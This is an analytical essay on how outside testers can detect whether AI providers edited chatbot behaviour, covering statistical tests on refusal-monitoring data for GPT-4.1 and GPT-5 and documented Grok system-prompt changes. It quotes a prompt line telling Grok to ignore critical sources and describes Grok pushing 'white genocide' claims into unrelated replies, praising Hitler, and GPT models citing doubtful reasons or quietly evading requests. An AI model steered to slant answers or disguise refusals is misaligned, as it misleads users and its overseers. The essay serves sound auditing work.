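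Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, which is stricter than many screens need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the average share of false alarms among the topics it reports. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k/m

The procedure then reports the k topics with the smallest p-values. If q is 5% and the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the reported topics will be false alarms. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* applied this correction to only eleven results, and one of them, a shift towards stricter grading, was no longer significant.

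The procedure helps most when many topics have changed. With 421 topics, the tenth-smallest p-value needs to be only 0.12% or lower. But in the case that matters most here, where an edit changed just one topic, that topic's p-value must still be 0.012% or lower, the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

Correcting for the number of topics is less of a burden when the tester can keep asking questions. In the betting test that Richter and colleagues designed, the tester declares a change when a starting wealth of 1 has grown to 20. A variant of Benjamini–Hochberg called e-BH uses these wealths instead of p-values and remains valid when topics share pages. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-BH to limit the share of false discoveries to 10% in automated searches for unusual behaviour in models. At that limit, a single changed topic out of 421 would need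 a wealth of 4,210. If each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2, reaching 4,210 takes 46 prompts, fewer than three times the 17 needed to reach 20.

Another remedy is to search in one set of data and test in another. Pope and colleagues divide their prompts into two parts before looking at any answers. A language model reads the answers to the first part and describes a possible difference between the two models. A second language model then tries to use that description to tell the models apart on the second part. Quirks in the first set of answers can't explain success on the second. Pope and colleagues still apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure afterwards, because they test many descriptions at once.

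### Testing the Israel case

Dai and colleagues collected ten pages for each topic and removed irrelevant ones, which left about nine on average. If the Israel topic kept all ten, GPT-4.1 refused two pages on 18 August and six on 1 September. In the simplest case, it refused four pages it had previously accepted and accepted none it had previously refused. In McNemar's test, four switches in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is not significant even before correcting for 421 topics. The percentages would also fit five pages, with refusals rising from one to three, and the same calculation would then give a p-value of 0.5.

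No topic with ten pages could have passed this test. Even if GPT-4.1 had gone from repeating all ten to refusing all ten, the p-value would have been 0.2%, well above the corrected threshold of 0.012%. Reaching that threshold takes at least 15 pages that all switch in the same direction. AI Watchman as it ran in 2025, with one reply per page in each round, could find candidates for a closer look but couldn't confirm any of them with this test.

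McNemar's test does not take into account how rarely pages switch, and this rarity makes the jump look more unusual. Over all the rounds, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 pages (5.55% of the total), sometimes repeating them and sometimes refusing. If these pages were spread at random over topics of ten pages each, a given topic would have a 0.15% chance of containing four or more. Among 421 topics, this would happen about 0.6 times. All four pages would also have to switch towards refusal, which reduces the expected number to roughly 0.04. On these assumptions, chance would be an unlikely explanation even after allowing for the search across all the topics.

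But the pages that a model sometimes refuses cluster by topic. GPT-4.1 already refused a fifth of the Israel pages on 18 August, more than five times its overall rate. Suppose it was always 40% likely to refuse each of the ten Israel pages. With one reply per page in each round, chance alone would then produce a rise of at least four refusals in about 5% of comparisons between two rounds. If GPT-4.1 had five topics like this, at least one would rise that much in about a quarter of comparisons. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how many topics were borderline, which Dai and colleagues don't report.

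The same jump would be much harder to dismiss as chance in DeepSeek. Its Chinese version was inconsistent on only 3 pages (0.10%) and its English version on 7 (0.22%), even though they refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China. Four newly refused pages on one topic would exceed the Chinese version's total of inconsistent pages.

GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. From 15 August, AI Watchman responded to such refusals by cutting the page to its first 19,000 characters and trying once more. This rule was already in force for the 18 August round, so its introduction can't explain the rise on Israel, but it would distort any comparison with rounds in July.

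The retry also makes the refusal count depend on the reason the model gives. Suppose GPT-4.1 refuses a page 60% of the time, whether the page is whole or shortened. If it always mentions length when it refuses, AI Watchman retries with the shortened page and records a refusal 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If it never mentions length, the recorded rate is 60%. A small change in how GPT-4.1 words its refusals could therefore look like a large change in what it refuses.

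Length may not be the real reason for these refusals, since GPT-4.1 called one page impractical to repeat but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. The Oversight Board gave a similar warning about models' explanations. If GPT-4.1 had become less willing to repeat long texts, it should have refused more long pages on every subject. Comparing the Israel pages with control pages of the same length would test this, but Dai and colleagues don't report the lengths of the refused Israel pages or the reasons GPT-4.1 gave.

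GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 received the same versions of the same Wikipedia pages, and GPT-5's behaviour didn't change, so a change in the text can't have caused the rise in GPT-4.1. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier, didn't flag more Israel-related pages either. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been trying out a policy on one model at a time. That is possible, but if the rise in GPT-4.1 was due to chance, there would be no reason to expect one in GPT-5 either, so the difference between the models is poor evidence for an edit.

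The results on Israel justify a closer look but don't establish that GPT-4.1 changed. One of the researchers has since described them more cautiously. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) write that the refusal rate "may have substantially increased", and they recommend asking each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Running every page 20 times would raise the cost of a GPT-4.1 round from about $55 to $1,100, but running only the Israel pages and their three sister topics 20 times would take about 800 requests and cost roughly $14.

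### Testing the abortion case

The jump in GPT-5's refusals of abortion pages is even weaker evidence on its own. GPT-5 newly refused two pages on 2 September, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and two switches in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5. GPT-5 refused 44 of 3,774 items in that round. If those refusals had fallen at random, about two of the 421 topics would have had two or more refusals.

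Dai and colleagues note that abortion became GPT-5's most refused category. But abortion is one of the few of their 52 categories that contain a single topic, so each refused page adds 10 points to its rate. Two more refused pages in the elections category, which has 25 topics, would have added less than 1 point. Categories with few pages will often have the highest rates, just as very small towns often have both the highest and the lowest rates of a rare disease.

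Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion were back at their earlier level a week later. The provider might have introduced a restriction and removed it within days, but the brief spike could also have occurred because GPT-5 happened to refuse two borderline pages in the same round. Nobody has reported repeated runs on GPT-5 that could distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence for GPT-4.1 is better because Dai and colleagues repeated some of its prompts. After the spike in the week of 8 September, they sent it each of four pages another 100 times.

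| Page | GPT-4.1 in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is the most informative. GPT-4.1 had not refused this page in any of the four regular rounds, including the one in the week of the spike. If its chance of refusing the page had always been 75%, the probability of four rounds without a refusal would have been 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. The result for "Abortion" is also evidence against a constant refusal rate. If the chance of an explicit refusal had always been 88%, the probability of none in the three rounds before the spike would have been only 0.2%.

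The exact figures are uncertain because the appendix omits the round in the week of 8 September and shows that the 18 August round was incomplete. If the incomplete round left out "Anti-abortion movements", the page passed only three times, and the probability rises to 1.6%. The researchers also picked the page after seeing the spike. GPT-4.1 had refused three of the ten abortion pages in that round, which left seven to choose from. Even if it had always been 75% likely to refuse each of the seven, the chance that at least one would pass four rounds would be under 3%, so the choice of page weakens the evidence but doesn't explain it away.

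The retry rule is a more serious problem. In a regular round, GPT-4.1 gets a second chance when it refuses and cites length. Dai and colleagues don't say whether it also got one in the repeats. If it didn't, and every refusal of "Anti-abortion movements" cited length, the equivalent rate in a regular round might be about 56% (0.75 × 0.75). A page with that rate would pass four rounds 3.7% of the time, which is still unusual but much less so than 0.4%.

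GPT-4.1 also failed to repeat the text in the other 12 replies to the page "Abortion", but it didn't openly refuse, and AI Watchman doesn't count such evasions. The model may therefore have avoided repeating this page in August too, without the system recording it. If so, only its way of avoiding the page changed.

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The repeats make that conclusion reasonable for GPT-4.1, although log-probability tracking flagged nothing on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025. But the repeats don't show that the increase was confined to abortion. "Skilled worker" is a poor control because GPT-4.1 never refused it and would probably have kept repeating it even after a general rise in caution. A page about Joe Biden or Donald Trump that GPT-4.1 refused about half the time would have been a far more sensitive control, and US political figures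 were the category it refused most often. If refusals had risen on those pages too, a general change would explain the abortion results without reference to the abortion bill that Texas legislators had passed on 3 September.

The researchers also had little time to see whether the increase lasted. Dai and colleagues submitted their paper on 24 September, about two weeks after the last round they discuss. Metaxa and Engler report that refusals returned to normal only for GPT-5, and they don't mention GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion. They acknowledge that the data can't prove what caused the changes.

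### Preparing a screen for its own false alarms

A tester can't collect more replies from a past date, so the hundred runs on GPT-4.1 had only single replies from August to compare with. A monitoring project can avoid this problem by testing a small sample of pages several times in every round, including some that the model refuses about half the time. If answers on a topic suddenly change, the project will then have repeated measurements from before the change for some of that topic's pages and for suitable controls.

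The tester can also hold back half of each topic's pages from the search. Suppose a topic has twenty pages, and the screen uses ten of them to look for jumps. The other ten also go to the model in every round, but the tester looks at their results only if the screen flags the topic. By then the topic and the direction of the jump are already fixed, so the tester needs only a one-sided test on the reserved pages and doesn't have to correct for the other 420 topics. If five reserved pages switch to refusal and none switches back, the p-value is 3%, and with eight it is 0.4%. If the screen flags several topics, the tester corrects only for the number flagged.

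Reserved pages can show that a change extends beyond the pages that first drew attention. But the model receives them on the same days, so they can't rule out a fault that affected a whole session, and the tester also has to repeat the measurement on other days. An untargeted update could shift the results for all twenty pages together, so the tester must also compare the size of the change with the changes on borderline control topics.

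## How much does it add that the shift followed a news event or a policy change?

Once a tester has found a change on one subject, it's usually easy to find a possible reason for it in the news. Dai and colleagues found one for each of their two reported jumps. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza, and its refusals on abortion rose around the time that Texas legislators voted on abortion pills. A shift that closely follows an event may well be a response to it, but the timing is good evidence only if a shift on a random date probably wouldn't have matched an event.

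### Naming the event first

Event matching tests whether a shift came closer to an event than chance would explain. Before looking at the topic series, the tester writes down the event, the direction in which the answers should move, and the event window, which is the time around the event within which a shift counts as a match. For example, the tester might predict that refusals about a drug will rise within seven days of a court ruling on it. The tester then draws several thousand random dates from the period the series covers and counts how many would have matched. If 2% would have matched, a real match has a p-value of 0.02.

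The random dates should be ones on which the provider could plausibly have changed the system. Companies release few updates over Christmas, and courts and parliaments do little then either, so even unrelated shifts will coincide with events more often than dates drawn from the whole calendar would.

People also tend to test chatbots on a subject when it is in the news. Someone who first asks about abortion in the week of a vote may discover a refusal that began months earlier.

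### How often a random date matches

Physicists who run gravitational-wave detectors have the same problem, because they need to know whether a disturbance in one sensor coincided with one in another by chance. Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020), in *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, give the probability that a random moment falls within a time τ of at least one event, before or after it. If events happen independently at an average rate λ, the probability is

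P = 1 − e^(−2λτ)

Suppose a relevant news event happens once every four weeks on average, and the tester counts any shift within two weeks before or after an event as a match. Then 2λτ is 2 × 1/4 × 2, or 1, and P is 63%, so nearly two-thirds of shifts unrelated to the news would still match an event. If the tester instead names one event in advance and counts only a shift within one seven-day window in the year, the probability is 7/365, or 1.9%.

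These figures limit how much a match can add to the case for an edit. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the event prompted the shift, divided by P, the probability of a match if it didn't. The first probability can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1/P.

| Events and window | Chance that a random date matches | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One every four weeks, two weeks either side | 63% | 1.6 |
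| One every four weeks, only the two weeks after | 39% | 2.5 |
| One named event, 60 days after | 16% | 6 |
| One named event, seven days after, tested every two weeks | 5.8% | 17 |
| One named event, seven days after, tested daily | 1.9% | 52 |

The fourth row allows for infrequent testing. If the tester can date a shift only to a 14-day interval, any interval that overlaps the seven-day window looks like a match, so the effective window is 21 days.

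The ratio is 52 only if every targeted edit on the subject would have been a response to that one event. If half of those edits were made for unrelated reasons, the ratio would be about 27.

The tester also has to estimate how often events happen. Essick and colleagues' formula, which allows for uncertainty in that rate, raises the 63% to 65% if the estimate comes from counting 13 events in a year. If the tester had counted none, the formula would still give 7%, because a year without such events doesn't mean they never happen.

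A more serious problem is that the tester can always find an event that fits by considering smaller ones. If no front-page story fits the date, a committee hearing or a senator's post might. Essick and colleagues deliberately search in a similar way, trying several thresholds for how loud a disturbance must be and keeping the one that gives the smallest p-value. They then run the same search at randomly chosen times to see how small a p-value it produces by chance. A tester who looked through a month of news for a match should likewise repeat the search on random dates.

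Several shifts that each follow an event are much better evidence than one. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, developed a method for counting such matches and used it to study whether floods trigger epidemics. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) applies it to terrorist attacks and online hate speech. The method counts only events that came before the shift. For N events in a period of length T, a random date falls within a time ΔT after at least one of them with probability

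1 − (1 − ΔT/T)^N

With 13 events in a year and a two-week window after each, a random date has a 40% chance of matching an event. Three matches out of four shifts would then be weak evidence, because chance would produce at least three matches 18% of the time. If the tester had instead named only four events in advance, with a one-week window after each, a random date would match 7.5% of the time, and at least three of four shifts would match by chance only 0.16% of the time.

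Donges and colleagues also calculate the share of events that were followed by a shift. People who search the news for a trigger rarely do this. In the example with 13 events, at least ten had no shift after them. Events often come in bursts, so their windows overlap and cover less of the year than the formula assumes. Comparing randomly drawn dates with the real calendar of events accounts for this overlap.

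### How long an edit takes to appear

How long after the event to look for a shift depends on which part of the system the provider would have changed. A new system prompt or filter can take effect within hours, as may have happened with Grok's overnight change, but retrained weights usually take much longer. For example, OpenAI dated one GPT-4o snapshot 6 August 2024 but didn't switch the gpt-4o alias to it until 2 October, 57 days later. Training the snapshot would have added to the delay.

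A tester who wants to allow for retraining therefore needs a window of at least two months. With one named event, that window limits the likelihood ratio to about 6. With an event every four weeks on average, 88% of random dates would match, which lowers the limit to 1.1. Timing can be strong evidence of a quick edit to a prompt or filter, but it's rarely much evidence that a company retrained a model in response to the news.

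The date in a snapshot's name can rule out some triggers. If OpenAI had finished a snapshot by 6 August 2024, later events can't have shaped its weights, though they could still have influenced the system prompt or the decision about when to deploy the snapshot.

Some events are also predictable. A company's lawyers may know for weeks that a legislature will vote on a bill, and may act before the vote. The window for a scheduled vote should therefore open before the vote, and the window for an unexpected scandal on the day it breaks. The tester has to fix both dates in advance, or they can stretch the window to include any shift they find.

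### The Texas abortion bill

Texas House Bill 7 allows private citizens to sue anyone who makes, distributes, mails or provides abortion pills to or from Texas, and to win at least $100,000, according to The Texas Tribune's *Bill allowing private citizens to sue over abortion pills* (2025). Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policy on abortion because of the bill, though they say they can only speculate.

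The Texas Senate's vote can't have caused GPT-5's new refusals of two abortion pages. AI Watchman dates every reply by the day its round of testing finished. The round with those refusals finished on 2 September 2025, and the Senate passed the bill on 3 September. An earlier step in the bill's progress, or the expectation that it would pass, could have caused them. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Approves Pathway for Suits Against Abortion Pill Suppliers* (2025) describes the bill as a key item on the governor's agenda for special sessions in July and August, so its passage was unsurprising.

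A shift in the model's answers could be matched to any of several dates in the bill's history. The tracking site FastDemocracy lists the bill's introduction on 20 August, the House vote on 28 August, the Senate vote on 3 September, the governor's signature on 17 September and its entry into force on 4 December. The Texas Tribune reports that a similar bill had passed the Senate in the regular session earlier that year and died in the House.

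The measurements are too imprecise to rule out most of these dates. AI Watchman's fortnightly rounds each took about ten days. If a model repeated a page in one round and refused it in the next, the change could have come at any time in a span of up to 24 days, or fewer when the rounds were closer together. Allowing seven days for OpenAI to respond, each date has an effective window of 31 days in which a shift could match it. The windows for the five dates from August to December together cover 90 days, or about a quarter of the year, so the likelihood ratio can't be above 4. If the year had three more abortion stories with one obvious date each, the windows could cover half the year and the limit would be 2.

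The content of the refusals doesn't fit especially well either with a rule prompted by lawsuits over abortion pills. Such a rule should mainly affect pages about the pills, but only one of the two pages GPT-5 refused, "Medical abortion", is about them, and none of the three that GPT-4.1 refused in the week of 8 September are.

Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals were back at their earlier level a week later, which is even harder to reconcile with the bill. The governor signed it on 17 September, according to KFF's *Texas Governor Signs Bill to Stop the Mailing of Medication Abortion* (2025). A company that had restricted its model for fear of lawsuits would have lifted the restriction just before the bill became law. The bill therefore adds very little to the evidence that GPT-5 was edited. The timing of GPT-4.1's refusals fits the theory better, but those refusals had less to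 do with pills.

The match for Israel is even weaker. The war in Gaza had been in the news for almost two years, so a shift on nearly any date would have matched it, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### When the event changes the facts

If a chatbot searches the web, an event can change its answers even if nobody at the company reacts, and the new answers may be correct. To check for this, the tester can switch off web search and also ask questions on the same subject whose correct answers the event didn't affect.

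*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, by Sarah Cen and six colleagues, used both methods. The researchers wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 ways. Of these, 415 were about things the campaign could affect, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy, and 158 were about things it shouldn't, such as the debate over healthcare before 2024. They added 32 control questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

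Eight of the twelve models had no web access. Three others were models from this group with a Google search tool added, and the fourth was from the search company Perplexity. The researchers asked them most of the questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November, and the control questions once a week. They turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance shows that the answers changed, though perhaps only in wording.

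Cen and colleagues found three such jumps in the models without web access, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. They could explain only the last, which appeared in GPT-4o alone and came when OpenAI switched the alias to the August snapshot. The vice-presidential candidates had debated on television on 1 October. Someone who looked only at the news would have found an event one day before the shift, but OpenAI had finished the new weights almost two months before the debate.

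The jump on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in prediction and exit-poll questions, but not in questions about how the election works. Two rival companies are unlikely to have edited their models' answers on the same subject on the same day. The tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku also used fixed snapshots, so new weights probably didn't cause the jump in those two models. A change in the researchers' own software could have affected both companies' models at once. Cen and colleagues note in a footnote that the study's Perplexity model also changed to a new version on 3 September, which suggests that they may have updated their software that day. A software change wouldn't explain why Gemini was unaffected, although its answers fluctuated so much that a small jump might not have shown.

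On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions the campaign could affect but not on the others. On 23 September, the model had predicted that an exit poll would still show Kamala Harris with a "net unfavorable rating". The next day it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A day later it added a remark about how income affects voting to an answer that had previously been only a refusal to predict. The researchers see this as a greater willingness to speculate.

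This shift looks more like a targeted edit because it affected answers about the campaign but not other election questions. But the model was again a fixed snapshot without web access, and the changes were slight. A change in serving hardware might have had the same effect, as it did in Kübler and colleagues' tests. Predictions may also be easier to disturb than factual answers. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals, but they don't link either September jump to an event.

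A match between the date of the shift and a news event would have been weak evidence of intervention. If a campaign produces one notable event a week, 58% of random dates fall within three days of one, so the likelihood ratio for a match can't be above 1.7.

GPT-4o with the search tool shifted again around 11 and 12 October, which could have passed for a reaction to campaign news. But its answers changed on both types of question, and the researchers, who had capped replies at 128 tokens to save money, noticed that more of its replies were being cut off. Truncation may also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search seemed not to react to anything, since many replies from the models with search used up their 128 tokens restating the question.

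Cen and colleagues also compared the adjectives that models associated with each candidate before and after Harris's nomination on 5 August. Joe Biden's scores fell for every adjective except "incompetent", as one would expect after he left the race. The researchers state that this comparison doesn't show the nomination's effect. The first period lasted 14 days and the second 99, so anything in the following three months, including all three jumps, counts as "after the nomination". The results also average models with and without web access, so they can't show whether the models changed or only the pages they found.

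### Two announced policies

A provider's own announcement should be a better test than a news event, because it gives the direction of the change and often the date. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card, a document about the model's behaviour and safety, described a shift away from outright refusals. AI Watchman found a matching drop in refusals, from 3.9% of the Wikipedia pages for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5.

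The reasons given for refusing make the agreement less impressive. Almost the whole fall came from refusals that cited the length of the text. Without them, the rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. If length was the real reason, GPT-5 refused to repeat sensitive material almost as often as GPT-4.1 did. Dai and colleagues suspect it wasn't, in which case some of the fall may come from pages that GPT-4.1 had refused to repeat because of their subject.

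GPT-5 also has more ways of declining that AI Watchman doesn't count. It often offers a summary, or a version without the graphic parts, instead of the text. Open refusals became rarer, as the announcement predicted, but the measurements don't show that GPT-5 withheld less.

In autumn 2025, many people believed OpenAI had announced a much narrower change. On 29 October, the company published new usage policies that prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. People on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT was no longer allowed to give such advice, and some lawyers celebrated. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

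The documents support him. Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice* (2025) explains that OpenAI had merged three sets of rules into one list. The Decoder found similar warnings in earlier versions. More than two weeks after the update, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still gave legal advice on request and would draft contracts. This is good evidence against a ban, but none of it measures a refusal rate, so a small rise in refusals could have gone unnoticed.

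The rumour came from confusing two kinds of policy. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product and doesn't instruct the model to refuse anything. Lawyers quoted by Bloomberg Government think the new wording was meant to shift liability to users. A revision to OpenAI's Model Spec, which does concern the model's behaviour, would be a much better reason to expect different answers. If someone had found a rise in refusals of legal questions in November 2025, the usage policy change would have seemed to explain it, because the subject, direction and date all matched, but OpenAI says the change had no effect on the model.

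### A jump on the day of an endorsement

Close timing can rule out chance without showing the cause, as in a study of the social network X. Media researchers Graham and Andrejevic looked for structural breaks (change points) in how much attention posts by prominent accounts received during the 2024 election campaign. They found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Graham later reported that views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for the other accounts. The researchers suspected that X had changed its algorithm.

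If a tester had named the endorsement in advance, a random date in the year would have had a 1 in 365 chance of matching it to the day. But Musk posted his endorsement shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump. The shooting would have brought people to X even if the company had changed nothing, and the endorsement made Musk part of the story. We would expect a jump on 13 July from either a change to the algorithm or a surge of public interest, so the date doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

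Comparing Musk's account with others helps a little. If people had only been following the news more closely, all the accounts should have gained, and they did. The abstract in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* describes a shift that affected every account in the study, which the researchers attribute to changes across the platform. Musk's larger rise could mean that X favoured him or that readers were especially interested in what he had to say that week. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know how often X showed his posts to people who hadn't looked for them, and they complain that X has become increasingly opaque to outsiders.

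For a language model without web access, public interest in a story isn't a confound, because it can't change the model's weights or instructions.

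## What do cases with a known cause look like?

For a few sudden changes, the company admitted the cause or published the instruction responsible. Most of these cases involve Grok, whose instructions on X changed repeatedly in 2025. A claim that someone changed Grok's instructions needs different evidence from a claim that xAI's leadership ordered the change. xAI has admitted to several changed instructions, but it blamed employees for the February and May incidents and a faulty update for the July one.

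### February 2025: an instruction about sources

Grok 3 came out in the third week of February 2025. By 22 February, The Decoder was reporting that Grok had called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. The next day, the X user lefthanddraft posted a line from Grok's prompt instructions on search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Latin Times (2025) reproduces the post and the reply from Igor Babuschkin, xAI's engineering chief, who confirmed that the line was real.

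Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, asked Grok the same questions and got the answer "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". This is consistent with the removal having worked, but it is only one answer, and The Decoder had also seen Grok defend Musk and Trump.

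The evidence that the instruction existed is stronger than the evidence that it changed the model's answers. Users had its exact wording and the company's confirmation, but no series of answers from before, during and after the edit.

The evidence about who approved it is weaker still. Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", and he may well have been right, but nothing outside the company supports his account. He also described the episode as proof that open prompts work. The Decoder noted that the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt, which Babuschkin explained as a precaution against Grok including it in replies by accident.

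### May 2025: one subject in answers to everything

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user had posted a picture of a dog, and another had asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Aric Toler of the New York Times was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC then reproduced it from several accounts, which ruled out a forged screenshot or an oddity in one person's conversation.

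The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI gave no explanation until late on Thursday, when it said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that "an unauthorized modification" had been made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

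When reporters asked Grok itself, it told Fortune (2025) on Wednesday about an instruction from "my creators at xAI". By Thursday morning it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Its Wednesday answers to CNBC had cited X posts and news stories about its strange behaviour, so its claim that it had been instructed may have come from that coverage. The claim was correct, but it added little to what had already been reported.

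Some users also got Grok to recite the supposed instruction, but Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that the wording was real. In Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*, he speculates that the instruction went to a separate component that searched X and passed its analysis to Grok. If so, asking Grok for its own system prompt would not reveal it. xAI said that someone changed the bot's prompt, but its statement leaves unclear exactly how the text reached the model.

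Outside evidence confirms the behaviour and its timing, but the main evidence that the change was unauthorised is the company's own statement. Musk had promoted the idea of "white genocide" for months, and on the Monday of that week the United States had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Either of these could have prompted an employee to act alone or a manager to order the change.

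A tester using control topics might have misread this case. Baseball would have been a reasonable control for South African politics, but Grok's answers about baseball changed too. If the tester had scored only whether each reply answered the question, scores would have fallen on every subject, as they would with a general fault. To see that the edit had pushed Grok toward one subject, the tester would have had to read the control answers and count how many mentioned South Africa.

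On 15 May, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" about South Africa could have affected this answer too, and reports that by 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources on both subjects. However, the South African replies had already stopped by the time Grok made the remark about the Holocaust, which fits poorly with this theory. xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

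### July 2025: a published prompt and a faulty update

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, as NPR reported. Over the weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connects this line with Grok's posts on Tuesday 8 July, in which it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

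Readers could notice the change in those replies without statistics, but explaining it was harder because two sets of instructions had changed within about two days. In its apology, xAI blamed the second change, the code update of 7 July that brought old instructions back into use. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the update was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk had given a different explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and so too easy to manipulate.

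These explanations can all be partly true, since users can bait a bot more easily if its instructions encourage it to offend. But the update can't easily explain everything users had noticed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), published less than nine hours after the update, described complaints about a renewed rightward tilt in Grok's replies, including one that said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Some of those replies probably came before the update. According to the same article, Grok's new public instructions were to assume that some media information was biased.

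xAI traced the sudden change in July to an error, but we have only the company's word for this. It said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, so outsiders couldn't run the old code to check. OpenAI's account of its goblins is better evidence of an accident because the company published the faulty reward and measurements of its effect.

The published line is also better evidence of management's approval than anything from February or May. xAI put it in a public document, withdrew it after the Hitler posts and restored a version of it on 15 July, according to The Decoder. A company is unlikely to restore a rogue employee's edit a week after a scandal. None of this shows that Musk personally ordered the line.

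Musk's involvement is clearest in the case where Grok changed its answer overnight about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. He had promised to "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025), and the new answer, low fertility rates, was a favourite concern of his. The timing is strong evidence because he had said beforehand which answer he disliked and when it would be fixed. It's reasonable to conclude that someone at xAI acted on his promise, though the reports don't identify the instruction that produced the new answer.

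### Old prompts on a fixed model

Once xAI was publishing Grok's system prompts, outsiders could use them to recreate and test earlier versions of the public bot. The New York Times did this in "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image", an analysis published in September 2025. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using the system prompts from different dates.

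This separates two causes that are mixed together in an ordinary topic series. Let y(w, s) be the average score of a model's answers with weights w and system prompt s. If both change between an old version (1) and a new one (2), then

y(w₂, s₂) − y(w₁, s₁) = [y(w₂, s₂) − y(w₂, s₁)] + [y(w₂, s₁) − y(w₁, s₁)]

The left side is the change that users see. The first bracket is the effect of changing the prompt with the new weights, and the second is the effect of changing the weights with the old prompt. Anyone with access to the new model and the old prompt can measure the first bracket, even months later, and repeat the measurement as often as their budget allows. Measuring the second requires the old weights, which the provider may have retired.

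The Times measured the first kind of effect. If answers under different prompts vary more than answers from repeated runs of one prompt, the prompt caused the difference, not retraining, users who baited the bot, or the code update of 7 July. The method doesn't show that the prompt was the only thing that changed on X, where Grok also drew on users' posts. It also doesn't show who wanted the new prompt.

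One of the questions asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

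Grok's answers also changed when xAI withdrew an instruction. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update after the Hitler posts shifted Grok's answers markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On 11 July, under new instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Chance could produce one such change, but it's a poor explanation for answers that keep changing when the instructions do.

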